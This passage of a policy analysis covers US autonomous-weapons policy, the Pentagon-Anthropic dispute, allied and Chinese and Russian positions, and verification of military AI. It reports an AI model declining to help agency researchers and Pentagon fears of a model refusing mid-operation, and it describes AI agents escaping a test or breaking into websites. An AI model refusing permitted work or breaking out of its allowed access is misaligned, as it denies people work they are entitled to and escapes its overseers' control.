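The US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained in Geneva that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's captain facing twenty incoming missiles may have time only to switch on the defensive guns and watch them, while an officer looking for one vehicle in a town can examine it before anyone fires. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that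 the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear how much judgment is enough.

Other parts are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. A drone sent to search a valley for half an hour should therefore not follow a lorry into the next valley. Operators must also be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

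Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them.

| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Required |
| Approved drone with substantially different software, targets or missions | Required again |
| Missile that homes in on a target its operator chose | Not required |
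| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision | Not required |
| Jammer that disables enemy equipment by itself, without physical force | Not required |
| Mines and cyber weapons | Outside the directive |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the design allows human judgment, that the weapon stays within its limits and resists tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, the weapon must also have performed reliably in realistic tests.

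The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review, though not the legal part, "in cases of urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises both the waiver and the secrecy around the process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, so either no programme had met the criteria or the Pentagon had excused those that did. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has still said little about how it applies the directive.

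The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous only through doctrine and policy. The description that governments agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 would cover these weapons because it is based on what a weapon can do.

In another respect, the directive is stricter than the Geneva text, because it requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous weapon. The Geneva negotiators dropped that requirement, and the American delegate wanted more time to discuss it. The United States therefore already imposes on itself a rule it was not ready to accept internationally.

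### Did the directive survive 2025 and 2026?

The second Trump administration has not repealed the directive, but it has ordered a rewrite and told the military to adopt AI much faster.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy was one of three memoranda issued on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises the three as an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed. The strategy told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, which may not do quite what its users want. It also called for the newest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. One of its projects is to develop software agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes.

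The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

NSPM-11 does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, orders rigorous testing, and holds commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. It also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions, although the policy statement that Congress adopted in December 2024 remains.

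Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, warned Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do about these risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons employed anyone to study civilian harm.

The officials who conduct the senior review still have their posts, but one of them has conflicting duties. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, must approve autonomous weapons before development and also get AI into the military quickly. In 2025, Hegseth cut about half the staff of the independent office that oversees operational testing, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The directive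 still requires realistic tests, but fewer people will be available to judge whether they are realistic.

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use many more drones. Under a memo of 30 November, a new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under another memo, signed in September, lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders are to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Weighing the danger of delay is defensible for a base under drone attack, where waiting can also kill people, but it would be a worse rule for weapons that search for targets among civilians.

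Congress may make the directive harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would turn the senior review into law, require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a register of failures and near misses. This text came largely from Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. But the same bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

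### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The January policy also told companies to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It refused changes that would have removed limits on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

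Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. It did not object to military work in general or to partly autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out, but that the law and the government, not a supplier, should set the limits. It also worried that a model might refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result.

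On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company's products from military contracts. In August a federal court in California overturned the designation made under a law concerning sabotage by an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found this designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly.

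The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break its terms of use. The majority considered this enough to make the Pentagon's concern reasonable, even without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

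The second ruling was enough to keep Anthropic out of much of the Pentagon's work. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it likely that the court would agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. Neither ruling settles when the military may use AI in autonomous weapons.

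OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and said the agreement protected the same two principles. The clause it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require human control over every attack, the clause is weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, was a further safeguard.

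The Pentagon has a reasonable case that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Few people would want a weapons manufacturer to decide which wars its missiles may be used in. But a supplier is free to decline work, and a contract limit would have been one of the few checks on military AI outside the Pentagon's control. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy. Foreign governments could fairly conclude that Washington wants sole control over whether it keeps its promises of restraint.

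### Britain, France, NATO and the EU

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so it leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American wording. Instructions issued in November 2024 add procedures, such as naming officials responsible for the risks of each AI project. Britain is also trying to find and strike targets faster. Its 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

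France rejects "fully" autonomous lethal weapons. Its defence ministry's ethics committee defined these in 2021 as weapons able to change their own rules of engagement beyond a set framework, without any assessment by the military command. The committee accepted weapons with more limited autonomy if commanders set their missions and limits. France has therefore given up a weapon that few commanders would want, but could still accept a drone that chooses among tanks in an area set by an officer.

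NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They are political commitments, and each member applies them to its own forces. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, only six months after defining what it needed. The purchase doesn't break any of the principles, but NATO has published too little for outsiders to judge how it tested the system against them.

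The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can use image-recognition software to find enemy soldiers without meeting any of the Act's requirements, but the Act applies if the police use the same software to find a suspect. EU legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is better suited to military AI. The exclusion makes it awkward for European governments to present the Act as a model of responsible AI, although many of them want a separate treaty on autonomous weapons.

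Since 2021 the EU has barred its defence fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, except for defensive systems. This goes further than most Western promises because a company that ignores it can lose funding. But member states can still develop such weapons with their own budgets.

### AI in the strikes on Iran

The best-documented recent use of AI by a Western military came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that those forces were using AI tools to search large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decisions about what to strike.

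The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Maven used Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, provide their coordinates and rank them by importance. If so, the military was relying on Anthropic's model while the government was trying to remove it. Cooper's statement did not confirm these details.

American forces said they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers could have had longer than that to check each target, because many people worked at once and some targets had been chosen long before the war. But the rate shows why the speed of such systems matters. Cooper's assurance would be true whether an officer spent an hour on a target or approved a list without reading it.

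A strike on the first day destroyed a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and by Iranian counts killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed old intelligence, because the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Some critics suspected that AI had selected the school, but no public evidence seems to establish that. People can be misled by outdated records without using software, but a program that draws on the same records could repeat the mistake faster and across more targets.

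Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only proposes targets does not need the directive's senior review. The Political Declaration covers such software but has no inspectors. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. The review would then cover decisions made before an attack, but officials could have to examine far more systems.

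### Does inconsistency destroy influence?

Critics argue that Western governments cannot persuade others to accept limits they avoid themselves. This complaint about double standards came up in the regional consultations on the REAIM documents. A diplomat who wants to reject Western advice can now point out that the US government endorsed careful testing and then proposed to cut most of its own testing office's budget.

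It is harder to show that the United States has broken a specific promise, because it never promised to give up autonomous weapons and the Declaration lets each government decide which safeguards are appropriate. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has fielded a weapon in violation of Directive 3000.09. The stronger criticism is that the rules allow so much, and the Pentagon reveals so little, that outsiders could hardly discover a violation.

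Governments also have reasons to keep internal rules regardless of foreign opinion. A test that stops a drone from mistaking buses for troop carriers saves lives whether or not China runs the same test. Such testing also protects American soldiers and allies from their own side's weapons. Gallego added that an accident could lead a host country to withdraw access to its bases or airspace. The administration wants to adopt AI as fast as possible, but it kept testing and controllability in its June memorandum, probably for such reasons.

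Defenders of the American approach add that rivals respond to the weapons a country builds rather than the example it sets. The United States itself provides some support for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior American defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If American leaders reason this way, Chinese and Russian leaders probably do too. But if this argument is right, American conduct still matters, because a new command built to field drones in large numbers will influence rivals much more than the wording of a directive, and will give them a reason to build more of their own.

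Inconsistency seems to damage the influence of the United States more than the norm itself. Most states still voted for the 2025 UN resolution on military AI after Washington turned against it, and Britain, France and other European governments can continue to propose rules. But it is now harder for American diplomats to ask other states to disclose how they review their weapons, because the Pentagon won't say how often it has used or waived its own review. Secret compliance can still protect civilians, but it gives suspicious governments no reason to follow. Soviet scientists, for example, did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons until they could visit the empty laboratories.

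## Have China and Russia changed course in response?

China and Russia have accepted some of the language on human control that Western governments promote, but there is no public evidence that either has cancelled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of it. This is only a limited test of whether leading by restraint works, because Western governments have shown little restraint in this field. The United States has not renounced any type of autonomous weapon, so China and Russia have mostly been responding to Western proposals rather than actual restraint.

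### What followed each Western move

The table lists the main Western moves and what China and Russia did afterwards, which was not necessarily a response.

| Western move | China afterwards | Russia afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2018, France and Germany promote a political declaration on autonomous weapons | Supports a ban on using "fully" autonomous weapons (April 2018) | Opposes new rules |
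| NATO adopts principles for military AI (October 2021) | Publishes a position paper on military AI (December 2021) | Defence ministry adopts its own policy on AI weapons (2022) |
| United States, United Kingdom and France promise human control of nuclear weapons (August 2022) | Accepts this for the launch decision (November 2024) | No matching statement with the United States |
| First REAIM summit and Political Declaration (February 2023) | Endorses the summit text but not the Declaration | Votes against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons (November 2023) |
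| Seoul summit text (September 2024) | Declines; parades new uncrewed weapons (September 2025) | Uses drones that, according to Ukraine, choose their own targets (2025) |
| A Coruña summit text (February 2026) | Declines | Does not endorse it |
| United States seeks a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Agrees | Not involved |
| Many Western governments seek treaty negotiations in Geneva (November 2026) | Joins the consensus on two more years of talks | Joins it too |

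China has endorsed general texts but declined more specific ones, and Russia has barely moved. On the UN resolutions about autonomous weapons, the United States has changed course most clearly. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 text. In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them in opposing the latest resolution, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. China did not vote against that resolution.

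### The weapons China would ban

In April 2018 China told the CCW experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a paper for the same talks, it listed five features that a weapon must have to fall into this category. Here is how they apply to a drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them by itself:

| Feature in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
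|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Probably |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, if the operator can call it back |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, because it looks for tanks |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and exceeds what people expected of it | No, if engineers fix its software before launch |

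The drone has only two of the five features, so China's ban would not apply to it. In 2022 China used the list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the law of war.

Critics say this ban would cover almost nothing. No army wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that may attack its own soldiers, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described the Chinese position in 2018 as strategic ambiguity. She noted that the Chinese air force was then promoting a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

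France's definition is nearly as narrow as China's, covering only "fully" autonomous weapons that can rewrite their own rules of engagement. In September 2026, China joined the consensus in Geneva on a much broader description of autonomous weapons, which would cover the tank-hunting drone. That may be a real change, but the description does not commit China to banning anything it covers.

The 2018 announcement is hard to credit to Western influence. At the time, most of the pressure for a ban came from campaigners and developing countries, while the United States opposed one. China could side with the majority and embarrass Washington without giving up any weapon it wanted, so diplomatic advantage is the simpler explanation.

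### Why China declined the summit texts

In a December 2021 position paper, China asked governments, particularly those of major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to make sure people can always suspend a weapon. It took similar positions in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Much of this resembles NATO's principles, but the resemblance does not show that China borrowed from them. Any army wants to be able to stop its own weapons, and the appeal against seeking absolute advantage is aimed at the United States.

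China gave no detailed reason for declining to endorse the text of the 2024 REAIM summit, saying only that it would remain open and constructive. One plausible reason is the clause on nuclear weapons, which went further than the promise Xi made to Biden two months later.

The official account of China's part in the 2026 summit, which Geopolitechs translates, does not explain the refusal either. The same article summarises reasons offered by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily who isn't a government spokesman. He says China distrusted vague terms such as "responsible use", thought the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology first, and feared the rules would entrench Western dominance. He adds that China is catching up quickly and wants to remain free to develop and deploy its own systems.

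The complaint about vagueness is weak, because China's own proposals include vague terms such as "AI for good" and "agile governance". The wish to catch up is a more convincing motive. A country that is behind loses more from a freeze than the leader does, which is also why Quarles and Killian thought in 1958 that a test ban might favour the United States. If Jin is right about this motive, a more carefully worded summit text would not have won China's support.

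Jin also mentions that each side, including the United States, fears the other would sign and then cheat, because military AI is secret and hard to inspect. Like the Dutch defence minister, he calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

China told the summit that it would continue to apply AI throughout its armed forces, stay out of an arms race and keep its policy transparent. But it does not seem to have published anything comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so foreign governments cannot tell which approvals a Chinese weapon needs or compare its promises with an internal rule.

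### Russia's case for existing law

Russia has made nearly the same argument since 2019, when it told the Geneva talks that highly automated weapons could hit military targets more accurately and strike fewer civilians by mistake. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records the fullest version, which Russian delegate Andrey Belousov gave before the vote in November 2023.

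He said that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. He argued that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and that states had shown they were useful for defence, fighting terrorists and dealing with mines. He did not accept that ethics or public conscience alone could justify banning a type of weapon. Russia opposed a treaty and a moratorium on development. It wanted to keep the discussion in the CCW, where the main developers take part and decisions need consensus.

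American officials also make the claim about errors, and it may be right for some weapons, but Russia does not seem to have published test results that would let others judge. Russia's reliance on existing law also does little to reassure other governments, because it has bombed Ukrainian cities for years.

The United States shared some of Russia's position. At the same meeting it supported the resolution but said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, and like Russia it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. Together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it had proposed draft articles that mainly clarified how existing law applies. This was probably the Western proposal that required the least of Russia, but Russia did not adopt it, which is a difficulty for the claim that Western moderation wins Russian support.

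Russia's acceptance of the Geneva mandate in November 2026 looks most like a concession, because the mandate calls for an instrument, which Russia had long said was unnecessary. But Russia gave up little by accepting it, since it can still block the result. A collapse in Geneva could have pushed the subject into the General Assembly. Western and other supporters of a treaty may have had some influence by threatening to take the subject elsewhere, rather than by example, since no Western government had given up a weapon first.

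### What are the two countries building?

The war in Ukraine gives Russia a strong reason to automate its drones. Both armies jam radio links, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot will usually miss unless it can finish the attack on its own. Since about 2023, videos of Russia's Lancet, a small drone that explodes on impact, have shown that its software can lock onto and follow a vehicle. But a person normally picks the vehicle, so the Lancet in this mode is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

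In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small Chinese-made computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. The claim about the parts is credible because Ukraine recovered them from wreckage. It is much less certain how often the drone attacks something that no person has chosen, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

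In November 2026 the German news agency DPA still reported that experts saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because a drone that picks its own target may not meet a strict definition of "fully" autonomous.

Western governments have been supplying Ukraine with similar technology. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for about 33,000 guidance kits from Auterion, a company with American and German offices. The kits let a drone keep following a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Russia had no Western restraint to match on this kind of weapon.

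Russia is also developing the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. The programme exists, but most claims about its performance come from the Russian government. Radio signals hardly penetrate deep water, so leaders might be unable to call a Poseidon back. A person would still order the launch, so Russia could promise human control over that decision without changing the weapon.

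The evidence on China comes mainly from parades, trade fairs and documents, because China has not fought a major war in this period. China bought Israel's Harpy in the 1990s and later displayed a very similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301, so it almost certainly has at least one autonomous weapon.

Less is known about newer systems. In November 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes, though advertisements often exaggerate. At its parade in September 2025 China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but spectators could not tell how autonomous they were. The following month Reuters reported, based on patents and procurement records, that the Chinese military was seeking drones that recognise and track targets with little human help.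 It could not establish which of the products were in service.

This evidence makes it very likely that China and Russia are making their weapons more autonomous, and fairly likely that Russia has tried letting weapons select targets in combat. Where operators still choose the targets, it may be because recognition software can mistake a tractor for a tank. An army that keeps a person in charge for that reason may stop doing so once the software improves.

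### The US–China dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China only "respects" that name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The agreement left most practical questions open. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents.

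If an AI agent from an American company escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent that, but only if the company had told the American government and officials there were willing to admit the mistake. Such a break-in is plausible, since nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

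The plans that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described for the US-China AI dialogue would not limit what either army builds. The subjects he mentioned are mostly dangers that neither government wants. They include agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models and keep "human judgment firmly in command".

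By early December neither government seemed to have announced any agreement on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear command, although the head of UNIDIR had urged both in July to address military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested to VOA that both leaders should be told quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command. Neither government has said it accepts her proposal.

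At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

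The chip dispute gives China another reason to talk. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said that China needs to stop the escalation of export controls and that friendly relations with Trump may help. Both governments also have reason to fear runaway software. These motives explain the dialogue better than any example of Western restraint, though Washington helped put incident reporting on the agenda. A working channel would still be useful, because officials who have used it for an incident at a hospital could use it in a military crisis.

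### Has China moved on nuclear risks?

In late April 2026, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks the United States had proposed. He saw them as a way to shift the burden of disarmament onto other countries. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association.

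Seven months later, in Shenzhen, both countries joined the United States in promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. This may not be a change of course. The declaration set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five recognised nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

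Xi went a little further by proposing regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that he did not change China's position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have over 5,000 each. A crisis line suits China because it involves no limits or inspections and treats China as an equal.

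Western restraint is very unlikely to have caused this shift. By then, New START had expired and Trump had threatened to resume nuclear tests. He also wanted a summit. American pressure may have contributed, as may Xi's wish for good relations with Trump.

American diplomacy probably helped produce Xi's earlier promise to Biden about nuclear decisions, but the policy behind it fits China's interests. The Communist Party tightly controls the country's warheads, and a machine that could launch them would weaken that control.

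Changes in China's nuclear forces could make the promise matter more. China has worked on systems for launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, and has begun to keep some missiles in silos at higher readiness, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of a yearbook by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. A country that plans to launch on warning has minutes to check an alarm, rather than the hours it would have if it planned to wait out an attack, so software that speeds up the assessment becomes more attractive.

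China also resists turning voluntary reassurance into an obligation. In August 2026 the United States and several other countries criticised China's July test of a long-range submarine-launched missile. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) quotes Li Chijiang, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, as saying that others should not exploit China's "goodwill" in announcing launches beforehand. China may well continue to announce launches, but decide for itself when and how to do so.

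### Producers outside a great-power deal

Even a firm agreement among the United States, China and Russia would leave other countries free to build and export autonomous weapons. Israel, the most experienced of these, has sold the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, to several countries, including India and Azerbaijan. The New Arab reports that Israel also uses ground robots in Gaza and has teamed them with armed drones in combat in southern Lebanon. Israel voted against the UN resolution in October 2026.

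Washington has some leverage over Israel. When the Pentagon learned in 2004 that Israel was doing further work on China's Harpys, it objected strongly, and the next year Israel agreed to consult the United States about sensitive arms exports. Such pressure can stop future sales, but China already had the weapon and could copy it.

Türkiye sells armed drones to dozens of countries. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, the year before, and that it could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that a person must approve each attack, and the panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone on its own. Türkiye is a NATO member, but it opposes a binding treaty and does not need American approval for most of its drone sales.

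India has been more a buyer than an exporter. It used Israeli-designed drones against Pakistan in May 2025, and its demand alone gives foreign suppliers a reason to keep improving them, though it now makes some of its own. Iran has had a larger effect by supplying Russia with Shahed attack drones and helping Russia build them domestically. Iran abstained on the 2023 resolution partly because the text did not define autonomous weapons. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), though nobody outside the country seems to have verified the claim.

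These exporters also make restraint harder for the great powers. If Russia can buy or copy a foreign design, a promise not to develop its own means less, and China and the United States would have to watch Russia's suppliers too. The electronics are even harder to control than the finished drones. The V2U uses a chip from a family that Nvidia sells for ordinary robots, and the chip reached Russia despite American export controls.

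## What could Western governments do next, and could anyone check it?

Western governments could take further steps, some of which don't need the agreement of Russia, China or even the United States. Most involve promises about software, which outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. It is easier to check how an autonomous weapon behaved in an attack than to check beforehand what it can do.

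### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Until 2020, American inspectors visited Russian nuclear bases under New START and compared the missiles there with the numbers Russia had declared. Satellites could look for undeclared ones, because a silo or submarine takes years to build and is hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which also include a network of 300 sensor stations that detect nuclear tests. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite visits from international inspectors, who at the time concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared. Baker's record is encouraging, but it leaves out any cheating that was never discovered.

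Inspectors have also told apart weapons that look alike. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked very similar inside its canister. American inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different reading from the SS-25's single one. Trained experts can independently confirm a physical measurement like this, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

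Suppose an inspector confirms on Monday that a drone's software waits for an operator's approval before firing. On Tuesday the army installs an update that removes this step. The drone looks the same, and the army can send the update to thousands of others overnight. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, therefore consider inspections a weak solution unless engineers find a way to monitor software continuously or build the limits into the hardware.

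They suggest that governments could instead limit a weapon's visible features, its behaviour or the chips it needs. A ban on all small armed drones, for example, would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missiles, not just those with nuclear warheads. But it is probably too late to ban small armed drones. Around 40 countries have armed drones of some size (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), and Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

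Governments have also lost interest in verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. This decline is more worrying than the 40 percent figure, which includes treaties from a time when hardly anyone expected inspections.

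Wan and colleagues think that lasting verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Military AI is also hard to observe from outside, but few governments fear a rival's targeting software as much as they feared its nuclear missiles, so they may not accept equally intrusive inspections.

### What could outsiders check?

Each kind of evidence that a government could share would also teach a rival something.

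| Evidence | What it would show | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Who must approve a weapon, and whether the rule has changed | Very little |
| Legal review of a weapon | Whether lawyers considered its targets and limits | Its intended use and known weaknesses |
| Test records | How often it fails, and in what conditions | How to make it fail |
| Logs of human approval | Whether a person approved a particular attack | Tactics and reaction times |
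| Incident investigation | What a weapon probably did on one occasion | How its sensors and software work |
| Inspection of computing hardware | Where an army or company trains and runs large AI models | The location and capacity of its data centres |

Policies are the easiest thing for a government to publish, but they don't show whether officials follow them. A government could also announce how many weapons its lawyers reviewed each year and how many they rejected, without naming the weapons. This would reveal little, but other countries would have to take the figures on trust.

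Test records would reveal more about a weapon, but they are also more dangerous to share. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the damage from exposing a weakness can exceed the benefit of an agreement. For example, if the records show that a drone can't recognise tanks under wet netting, an enemy can use wet netting to hide its tanks.

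In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest a compromise in which governments explain how they test military AI without revealing what a particular weapon can do. The United States already treats legal reviews this way, encouraging other countries to conduct them but not sharing its own reviews of specific weapons.

Logs of human approval could provide better evidence. Altmann, a German physicist, describes a system for remotely operated weapons that he and Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013:

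1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The weapon separately records when it fired. The army keeps both recordings.
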